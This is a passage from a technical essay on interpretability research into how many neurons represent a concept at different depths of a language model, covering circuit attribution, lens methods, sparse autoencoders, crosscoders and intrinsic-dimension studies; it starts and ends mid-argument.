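For the neuron with a gate product of 3 and an input product of 2, the credit is 11.4, twice the activation of 5.7. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each gated layer. Without this step, a path through ten such layers would get 1,024 times as much credit as it should.

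Arora and colleagues then kept the $k$ highest-scoring nodes, where a node is one neuron at one token position, and set all other neurons to their averages. The attention sublayers kept running. They tested each set of nodes, or circuit, in the original model with two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

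Here $M$ is the intact model, $C$ keeps the real activations of only the neurons in the circuit, $\overline{C}$ keeps those of only the neurons outside it, and $\varnothing$ keeps none. For example, if the intact model favors the right verb by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.8, the remaining neurons alone by 0.2, and the fully averaged model by 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

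The completeness score helps distinguish information that is repeated from information that is spread across neurons. If the model had two full copies of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, a circuit containing one copy would be perfectly faithful, but the neurons outside it could still produce the right verb, so completeness would also be close to 1. A score near 0 rules out a usable copy outside the circuit, though the circuit itself could contain more than one.

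With RelP, about 200 nodes brought both measures close to perfect, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million nodes, and the circuit contains less than 0.01% of them.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE entries to do equally well, but RelP closed the gap. The comparison did not favour neurons, since the SAEs had 32,768 entries per layer, more than twice the number of neurons, and a circuit could also include an SAE's error term, which contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and wider SAEs made little difference.

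RelP reached the same faithfulness with fewer neurons because it ranked them better. A still better ranking might reduce the number further, so 200 is an upper limit, like the ranks in Oskin's test. The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

### Where the agreement neurons are

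Arora and colleagues do give a breakdown by layer. High-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly over the depth of the network, at least compared with coordinates of the feed-forward outputs, which were concentrated in the last two layers. For phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", they also list the 100 top-scoring nodes:

| Token | Nodes | Layers (0–31) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("secretaries") | 14 | 12–25 |
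| Preposition ("near") | 4 | 15–19 |
| Noun before the verb ("cars") | 82 | 18–31 |

None of the 100 is in the first 12 layers, and 54 are in the last four. The neurons at the subject mostly encode whether the noun is plural, while those at the last noun, where the model has to predict the verb, mostly encode which verb form should come next. The table therefore compares two features, and it shows that choosing a verb form involves more high-scoring neurons than registering a plural noun. It doesn't show how many neurons either feature would need at each depth, so it isn't evidence that a concept spreads over more neurons in later layers.

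The 100 nodes belong to 91 different neurons, because some neurons appear at several positions. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and appears at both the subject and the preposition. Many neurons contribute to the choice of verb, and at least some of them are good detectors on their own.

### Capitals and sums

The same paper has examples more abstract than a plural. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After excluding 12 neurons that are active on almost every input, they found that 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely answers to this question.

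They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" neurons were in layers 0 and 5, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31. The "Texas", "state" and "capital" groups had neurons in both early and late layers.

To check these labels, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing just one neuron, in layer 23, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the dataset's 50 questions. Picking 23 neurons by hand from 257 favors those with clear descriptions, so the groups are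 weak evidence about the other 234, but the interventions show that the chosen neurons have effects that roughly match their labels.

Addition gives a cleaner test because nobody has to judge what the concept is. The last digit of a sum depends on both numbers, so no single input token determines it. Arora and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer separated one last digit from the other nine. They found one for each of the ten digits, with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 (a low AUC is just as informative, because reversing the neuron's sign makes it high). Their example of a last-digit neuron is in layer 21, and an example of a tens-digit neuron is in layer 28.

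The result shows that some abstract features have a nearly sufficient neuron late in the network, so abstract concepts in late layers don't always need many neurons. It doesn't show how common this is. The AUC is for attribution scores, which combine a neuron's activation with the answer's sensitivity to it. This sensitivity also varies between sums, so a probe that uses only the activation might do worse.

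### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Tigges and colleagues counted neurons by how active they are in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in this model consists of many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one further expert processes every token. The experts the router chooses have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 most active of these in each layer and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

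The rule keeps the same number of neurons in every layer, so this result cannot show whether late layers need more than early ones. It also describes the chosen experts better than the layer as a whole, because the expert that processes every token stayed intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up post on LessWrong, put the share at about 18% with that expert's neurons included. This fits an expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. If that expert's neurons can also be dropped, keeping 12% of all the neurons, or about 550 per layer, gives the same rise in loss.

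The main purpose of the follow-up was to see whether the result holds in other models. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token uses the whole feed-forward layer, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons that stayed within it. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose all the same:

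| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons kept rose while their share fell because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Much of the rise in the number kept comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The average number kept per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The residual stream grew 8.4-fold, from 640 to 5,376 coordinates, so the larger model's layers used slightly fewer neurons on average relative to the size of the vector they write to.

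The 2.9% limit is also stricter for larger models in absolute terms. The loss of a small model can increase from 3 nats by 0.087 nats, while that of a large model can increase from 2 nats by only 0.058. Ranking neurons by activation also ignores the length of their output vectors. A neuron with activation 5 and an output vector of length 0.1 changes the residual stream less than one with activation 1 and a vector of length 1. A ranking that accounted for this might need fewer neurons.

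The post gives no breakdown by layer. To get one, researchers could limit the active neurons in a single layer, leave the other layers intact, and find the smallest number that keeps the rise in loss below a fixed value. That count still would not show how many neurons each concept uses. If a layer needs 3,000 neurons on a token, it might be representing 3,000 concepts with one neuron each or 1,000 concepts with three each. For the same reason, the larger numbers in larger models could mean that these models represent more concepts at once rather than that they spread each concept across more neurons.

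The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needs about 105,000 neurons per token, some 500 times as many as the 200 nodes that Arora and colleagues needed for the agreement circuit in a model of similar size. Neither figure is the number of neurons per concept, and both can be right because the two tasks differ greatly. Keeping the loss low requires the right probabilities for every possible next token in all kinds of text, whereas the agreement circuit only has to make one of two verb forms more likely than the other. In the agreement test, neurons outside the circuit also keep their average values, which already carry the information that the text is a short English phrase and that a verb is due.

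In the follow-up, expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to them. A router that sends similar tokens to the same expert would have this effect, because each neuron then receives a narrow range of tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

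### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also asked what each neuron does. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. For these activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later components used its output, then grouped these small circuits into clusters, or modes. Two passages that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

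Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that the paper accompanies, Cammarata makes the broader claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Both claims depend on how finely one divides the modes, because a coarse grouping could merge two jobs into one and a fine grouping could split a single job into several.

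The descriptions come from AI agents that experiment on a neuron and then summarize what it does. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it fires strongly. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
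- Agents wrote new text from the description, and it made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is easy to rule out, as it was for Gurnee and colleagues' probes, so "American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado" as a description of a Colorado neuron. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation, because the predicted activations have to be the right size on the right tokens. But the simulation covers only passages where the neuron is very active, and the many weak activations could follow a different pattern.

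A high score also means more if an arbitrary direction would score lower. Any direction in activation space, including a random mixture of neurons, responds to some passages more than others, and an agent may find a description that fits those passages. This risk is real, since Heap and colleagues' SAEs got similar explanation scores on trained and random models. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, which address whether neuron axes look more orderly than arbitrary directions.

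These results are for the model as a whole. Comparing layers would require the number of modes and the description scores for each one. It would also require a baseline of random directions from the same layer, since directions in general may be easier to describe at some depths than at others.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron responds to many inputs but always adds a multiple of the same vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. They used this approach to re-examine three common objections to interpreting neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts involve many neurons at once.

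To read the output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement, one makes a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and records how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many prompts and positions is a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the result into scores for vocabulary words. For neuron $j$ in that layer, the effect on these scores is

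$$W_U J_\ell\,(h_j\, w_{\text{out},j}) = h_j\,(W_U J_\ell\, w_{\text{out},j})$$

The part in brackets on the right is fixed. The activation $h_j$ only scales it or, if negative, reverses it, so each neuron has one list of words it promotes when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page notes that the matrix must be fitted separately for every model. Because the matrix is an average, a neuron's effect in a particular passage can differ from its listed one.

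Reading a neuron by its inputs can give a very different result from reading it by its output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

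This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its useful contribution is $-w_{\text{out}}$. Decoding $w_{\text{out}}$ itself would give the words the neuron suppresses. Its positive activations are weak by comparison because they require a negative gate product, for which Swish never goes below about −0.28.

Neurons like this one can exist because several situations may call for the same next step. A list of these situations looks incoherent to a reader who does not know what they have in common, which may be a word that has not yet appeared in the text. Conversely, two neurons that fire on the same French passages could have different outputs, one promoting French articles and the other French place names. Researchers can read a neuron's inputs to learn when it is active and its outputs to learn what later layers receive from it.

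#### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the toy absolute-value networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, some shared neurons wrote to the outputs of two features every time they fired. If language models used this arrangement widely, many neurons would contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that few do.

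The figure describes what a neuron adds on a given occasion, which is a narrower claim than "99% of neurons are monosemantic". The John neuron passes even though its inputs are unrelated. The J-lens also expresses everything in vocabulary words. Oskin's clause-boundary operator matched no word, so if a neuron added "John" and a similar signal together, the lens would show only "John". A vector that weakly mixes dozens of concepts is also a problem, because it may not resemble any pair of concepts. The result is strongest for neurons that help select words and weaker for those whose output only later layers use.

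#### The same output in another layer

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own coordinates, a vector that means "John" in one layer would have a different effect in another. Methods such as the tuned lens, by contrast, learn a separate change of coordinates for each layer.

This is their main evidence about depth, and it concerns the meaning of outputs, not the number of neurons that share a concept, but it could make that number easier to measure. If "John" has about the same direction in most layers, researchers can count the neurons in each layer that write along it, and repeat this for many concepts. A rise in the count from early to late layers would be evidence for Oskin's pattern on the output side. Researchers would have to exclude neurons whose vectors match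 the direction but that are never active when the concept is relevant.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that facts do involve many neurons, since they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled the fact through several paths that ran through them.

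We would expect to have to change many neurons if the code were redundant or distributed, but here there could also be a simpler cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that five neurons each add 1 to the score of "Austin". One responds to Texas, and the others to state capitals, Texan politics, cities in the region and the university there. If "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 2.5, removing any two of the five leaves the answer unchanged, and removing any three makes it wrong. Yet no neuron is a copy of another, and each has a clear meaning. The number of neurons that must be removed depends mainly on the size of the lead.

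The Austin neurons that Arora and colleagues found, for Dallas, Texas and saying a capital, seem to form what Olah calls a compositional code, where each neuron stands for one part of the whole. However, their tests covered only a small, hand-picked part of the circuit. The French example in the four-neuron layer used a distributed code instead, in which no neuron could identify the language alone.

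There is some evidence that neurons are readable enough to be chosen by meaning. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens words, without any training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This gap is unsurprising because harmful text includes subjects with little in common, such as threats, weapons and fraud, and a trained classifier can combine evidence from neurons that a search by meaning would miss.

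A sparse probe can't distinguish the two kinds of spread. If "the capital of Texas" needs 20 neurons, the curve of scores against $k$ looks the same whether each neuron is a meaningless fragment or stands for something a person would recognize, such as Texas or state capitals. To find out, researchers have to describe each neuron from its inputs and outputs, then test whether changing it has the effect the description predicts. The studies of ordinary models suggest that, at least for facts, a concept can be spread over many neurons that are each still readable.

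## Comparing layers when the coordinates may change

A concept can look more spread out in one layer than in another just because the reading method fits that layer badly. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the last layer represents "Paris" along (1, 0). In a middle layer, the direction for "Paris" is (0.6, 0.8), and later layers convert one into the other. In that middle layer, neuron 1 writes along (0.6, 0.8), so it carries the concept alone. Neuron 2 writes along (0.8, −0.6) and has nothing to do with Paris. Someone who searches the middle layer for the last layer's direction finds that

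$$0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.8\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (1,\ 0)$$

and concludes that "Paris" takes two neurons, with the larger share coming from the wrong one.

A k-sparse probe trained separately on each layer's neurons avoids this problem because it learns its own weights and never uses the residual stream's coordinates. The problem affects methods that carry a direction or a decoder from one layer to another. One such method interprets a unit by the vocabulary words it promotes, and Oskin used it to conclude that the abstract operators in late layers have no corresponding word.

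Coordinates may not change with depth. The residual stream's lack of preferred axes, to which Oskin attributes poor readings in the middle layers, cannot be the whole cause. Without preferred axes, the entire stream can be rotated, but every layer must share the same rotation because the stream passes earlier outputs forward unchanged. For a concept to move, some layer has to cancel the old vector and write a new one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that such moves may be uncommon for the concepts they studied.

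### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let $r_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $u_{\ell+1}, \dots, u_L$ the updates that the remaining layers add. The model's scores for the next token are

$$W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(r_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell+1}^{L} u_i\Big)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum. It applies the final normalization to $r_\ell$, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the decoded predictions approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

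The logit lens works less well in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favored some words. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

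Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. First, the missing updates may not average to zero, so leaving them out gives the unembedding matrix an unusual input. Second, the statistics of the residual stream change with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4, and even with those coordinates excluded, the covariances of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are.

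The tuned lens adds a correction for each problem:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(r_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell\, r_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, which makes the lens identical to the logit lens. As text runs through the frozen model, training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities closer to the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues did this for 250 steps per layer, without changing $W_U$. In the Paris example, the correct matrix has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). It sends neuron 1's output to (1, 0) and neuron 2's to (0, 1), so the lens attributes "Paris" only to neuron 1.

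The tuned lens predicted the models' outputs much better than the logit lens. A lens trained on one layer also worked on nearby layers with little loss, but it did worse the more the layers' covariances differed. However, a change in covariance doesn't show that any concept has moved, because new features in later layers change the covariance even if every old feature stays in place. A learned lens also doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that, on image tokens in four vision-language models, a learned lens beat the logit lens for only one model, by 1.8 percentage points.

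A more serious problem is that the tuned lens can do more than change coordinates. Since it is trained to match the model's final prediction, it could learn to turn the direction for "France" into the word "Paris", even if the model only does so several layers later. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions most important to the lens tended to have a large effect on the model too. But according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step.

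The Jacobian lens is not trained to match the model's output, but how well it works still varies with depth. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Its readings are noisy in earlier layers and mostly repeat the upcoming output in later ones.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation for the failure in early layers. If the activations $r$ follow a normal distribution and $f$ is the map from them to the later states, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit:

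$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(r)] = \text{Cov}(f(r), r)\,\text{Cov}(r)^{-1}$$

With other distributions, the average derivative and the slope of the best linear fit can differ. For example, if $x$ is always 1 or −1, then $x^3$ equals $x$, so the best line has slope 1, but the average derivative of $x^3$ is 3. Even the best linear fit misses any curvature in $f$. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer got closer to the output. So if a lens cannot name a concept in an early layer, the concept may still have a word that the lens is too inaccurate to find.

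### What Oskin could decode

In the middle layers of Oskin's set-operator model, decoding accuracy was about 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30–0.36 with a learned lens. Oskin illustrates the difference with the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst".

Words related to this completion appear only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but about six layers earlier with the learned lens. In the feed-forward output of layer 3, "worst" ranks fifth, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and in that of layer 5, "opposite" ranks first. The attention output of layer 5, read at the word "of", gives "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". Oskin concludes that the middle layers determine that the sentence needs an opposite and a superlative, and that the last layers select the word.

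The example is suggestive, but the comparison favors the learned lens. Oskin read the logit lens only at the last position, while the learned lens could use whichever position gave the most relevant words. This difference affects the attention reading in layer 5 but not "worst" or "opposite", which both came from the last position. Those two words could instead appear because the lens was trained to anticipate the output. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 5 and checking whether "worst" becomes less likely would help show whether the model uses that feed-forward output in this way.

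Oskin then counted how many units have a readable output. Although 78% of the feed-forward operands met the criterion for a selective detector, only 38.7% could be decoded through the logit lens to a nameable category of words. When Oskin also gave each unit its own learned lens, the share that could be decoded with at least one of the two lenses rose to 65.3%, and in one middle layer it rose from 15% to 73%.

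That 35% overstates the share of clean detectors without a name, because 22% of the operands were not selective. Oskin states that every decodable operand is also selective. If this remains true with the learned lens, only 12.7% of the operands are selective but nameless. This figure is approximate because the two percentages may have different denominators. The 38.7% is 7,131 out of 18,432, but 18,432 is the number of operand pairs in the model, which has twice as many operands.

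About 7,000 units fitted Oskin's seven categories, which is close to the number that counted as decodable. So a unit that promotes a coherent group of words outside those categories may have been counted as not decodable. The second lens also gives each unit another chance to pass, so part of the rise to 65.3% could be luck. Decoding random vectors in the same way would show how large that part is.

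Only about 10% of the units in the final layer could be decoded. Different coordinates cannot explain this, because the learned lens for that layer is almost the identity. Oskin attributes it to these units making small adjustments to the scores of many words. The share of units that could be decoded directly was highest in the middle of the network, where decoding the whole stream worked badly. These two results are compatible because the stream is a sum of many outputs, and the sum can be hard to decode even if many of the outputs are not.

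### Having no word and having no single unit

Oskin describes the nameless units and the distributed operators as "the same phenomenon seen twice". But whether a concept has a word depends on the direction that its units write, while whether it is distributed depends on how many units it takes to detect or write it. All four combinations are possible:

| | One unit is enough | Several units are needed |
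|---|---|---|
| Has a word | A neuron that promotes "John" | The choice of "have" over "has" |
| Has no word | A unit that tells later layers how deeply a clause is nested | A clause boundary, as Oskin describes it |

The unit for nested clauses is hypothetical, but Oskin's final layer has many units that are selective but can't be named. Such a unit could be the only one that tracks its concept. There may be no word for most of what a model represents. In Claude models, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the part of an activation that can be reconstructed from a few word directions never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

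The method can also create a link between the two properties. If all 50,000 words in a vocabulary start with a score of 0 and a unit raises one word's score to 12, that word has a probability of 76%. An equal mixture of 20 such units, each for a different word and with perpendicular outputs, gives a single direction. If this direction has the same length as one unit's output, it raises each of the 20 scores by only 2.7, and the 20 words together have a probability of 0.6%. The mixture therefore appears to have no word, although every unit in it has one. If Oskin's distributed operators are mixtures of this kind, they would have no word even if each of the underlying concepts had one.

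A fairer test would choose the concepts in advance and measure the two properties separately in the same layer. For each concept, researchers could find how many neurons a probe needs and then decode the direction those neurons write. If nameless concepts needed more neurons than nameable ones of similar frequency, that would support Oskin's link.

### One autoencoder for every layer

Another approach is to use a single dictionary for all layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on residual stream vectors from all layers together, mainly in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each layer's vector was a separate training example, and the autoencoder could use 32 dictionary entries, or latents, to describe it. Because the residual stream carries information forward, Lawson and colleagues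 expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and the layer could differ from token to token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated a latent's activations as a distribution over layers. For latent $j$ on token $t$, the share of layer $\ell$ is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(t,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(t,\ell')}$$

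where $h_j(t,\ell)$ is the latent's activation there. Consider a latent that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. On each token the variance of the layer number is 0, but over all tokens it is 9. In the trained autoencoders, the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the latent's variance over all tokens. The latter was large, at 54–88% of the variance over all latents and tokens together.

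If features moved to new coordinates from layer to layer, a learned change of coordinates should make latents stay active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens applied before the autoencoder. On single tokens, latents were somewhat more spread over layers, but the overall pattern remained. This suggests that drifting coordinates are not the main cause of the pattern, though a lens trained to predict words may not align features that don't correspond to any word.

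The autoencoder could be part of the cause. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled them before encoding. A feature that one layer writes and later layers don't change therefore makes up a shrinking share of the vector, and its latent can drop out of the 32 strongest while the feature is still present. An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent. The study also doesn't show how many neurons write each latent, so it is not evidence for or against concepts being spread over more neurons in later layers.

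### Features spread across layers

A concept can also be spread over several layers. Suppose the neurons in each of layers 5, 6 and 7 supply a third of the evidence that a passage is ironic. Any one layer gives only a weak signal, and all three are needed to identify irony reliably. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition when many such concepts share the same units. Under the stricter definition, there must also be more features than dimensions across those layers.

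Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced a tool for finding such features. A crosscoder reads several layers at once and describes them with a single list of feature strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

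Here $a^\ell$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ and $\hat a^\ell$ is its reconstruction. Each feature has its own direction in every layer, so a crosscoder can represent a concept whose coordinates change. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design but dropped it because a single set of strengths for all layers cannot show at which layer a feature becomes active. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses the same idea to track features across training snapshots of a model instead of across its layers.

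*fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the length of a feature's direction in each layer can be a misleading measure of how widely the feature spreads. In standard crosscoders, the lengths were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active. Judged by the number of layers that determined their activity, most of the features were not cross-layer features.

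A crosscoder trained on the residual stream can find a feature at several layers even if only one layer writes it, because a feature written at layer 3 also has a direction at layers 4, 5 and 6. Training the crosscoder on what each feed-forward layer adds would come closer to showing whether several layers compute a concept together. Researchers would still need to remove individual layers' contributions, because two layers can each add a full copy of the concept.

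### Dimensionality by depth

Some researchers measure the geometry of whole layers without choosing any concepts. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

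The estimate uses distances between neighboring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so

$$\frac{\text{distance to neighbor } 2k}{\text{distance to neighbor } k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

On a flat sheet the ratio is about 1.41, and in ten dimensions it is about 1.07. Cheng and colleagues tried different values of $k$ and chose a range where the estimate was stable.

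The study used five models with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters each. Every data point was the residual stream at the last token of a different 20-token passage. The estimates were in the tens, far below the 4,096 coordinates of the stream, and they peaked in the intermediate layers. In most of the models the peak started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Text with shuffled words and untrained models produced no such peak, so the peak depends on learned processing of language.

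Around the peak, probes for sentence length and specific words became less accurate, while probes for word order, odd words and implausible sequences of events reached or came close to their best accuracy. Models whose peak started earlier also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the model's error.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) seems to find the opposite. It reports that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, and it mainly studies Qwen3 models. Its estimator also compares distances to nearer and farther neighbors, but its data points come from successive steps of the models' solutions to school mathematics problems.

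Zhang and colleagues tested for abstraction with sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern, ABBA, but share no words. They trained a probe to recognize the patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. Both studies find that abstract information becomes easier to read around the middle of the network as surface information weakens, but they disagree about whether the dimension rises or falls when this happens.

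The results may not conflict, because the samples differ so much. Thousands of unrelated passages vary in topic, style and grammar, and a layer that represents all of these will have a high dimension. Steps in mathematical solutions vary in fewer ways, and if the middle layers discard the exact wording, the dimension can fall. The same layer could therefore have a high dimension on the passages and a low one on the solution steps. The studies also used different models and estimators, so testing this explanation would require applying both estimators to both kinds of text in one model. Cheng and colleagues mention a similar disagreement with earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, which linked semantic information to a drop in dimension, and suggest that differences in method explain part of it.

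Neither study measures how many units represent each concept. Rotating a local code into a distributed one changes neither the intrinsic dimension nor the rank of a layer's output, and adding exact copies of a concept doesn't increase the intrinsic dimension. A peak in the middle layers is therefore compatible with local, redundant and distributed codes. Intrinsic dimension also differs from Oskin's effective causal rank, which counts only linear directions that the loss depends on.

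### A checklist for a fair depth profile

To show that concepts become more spread out with depth, a study would have to keep everything but the layer the same.

1. Use the same concepts, the same text and the same token positions at every layer. Position matters because Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found that adding about 100 words of filler after a phrase, and reading the model at the last word, moved information about the phrase into deeper layers.

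2. Fit the probe or lens separately for each layer, with the same amount of data and training, and test it on new text. Apply each layer's lens to the other layers too, to see how much the fit depends on the layer. When the aim is to find intermediate steps, compare a tuned lens with one that doesn't learn from the final output.

3. Compare only layers where the method works about equally well. Large probes provide this check for k-sparse probing. For a lens, measure how well it decodes concepts known to be present, with random directions as a baseline.

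4. Report the number of neurons a concept needs separately from whether it has a word. Measure the neurons' own activations as well as the residual stream, because the stream also contains what earlier layers wrote.

5. Check whether neighboring layers share the work. Probe the neurons of two or three adjacent layers together, and see whether this reduces the number needed from each layer or only adds copies.

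6. Report every layer, with its position as a fraction of the model's depth. In Bogdan's 28-layer Llama model, information about how two objects are related peaked in layers 8–12. In an 80-layer one it peaked twice, in layers 12–16 and 25–33. By layer number, the first of these peaks is closer to the small model's. As fractions of depth, the small model's peak is at 29–43% and the large model's are at 15–20% and 31–41%, so the second is the better match. A study that sampled only a few layers could have missed the dip between them.

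## Telling superposition from other causes of spread

Even a fair comparison of layers would show only how many neurons represent a concept at each depth, not why. Superposition is one possible cause, but a layer with room for all its features can produce similar measurements in at least four other ways.

| Cause | What happens in the layer | Observation that separates it from superposition |
|---|---|---|
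| Unaligned features | Features are at right angles, but not along the neuron axes | One rotation gives every feature its own coordinate |
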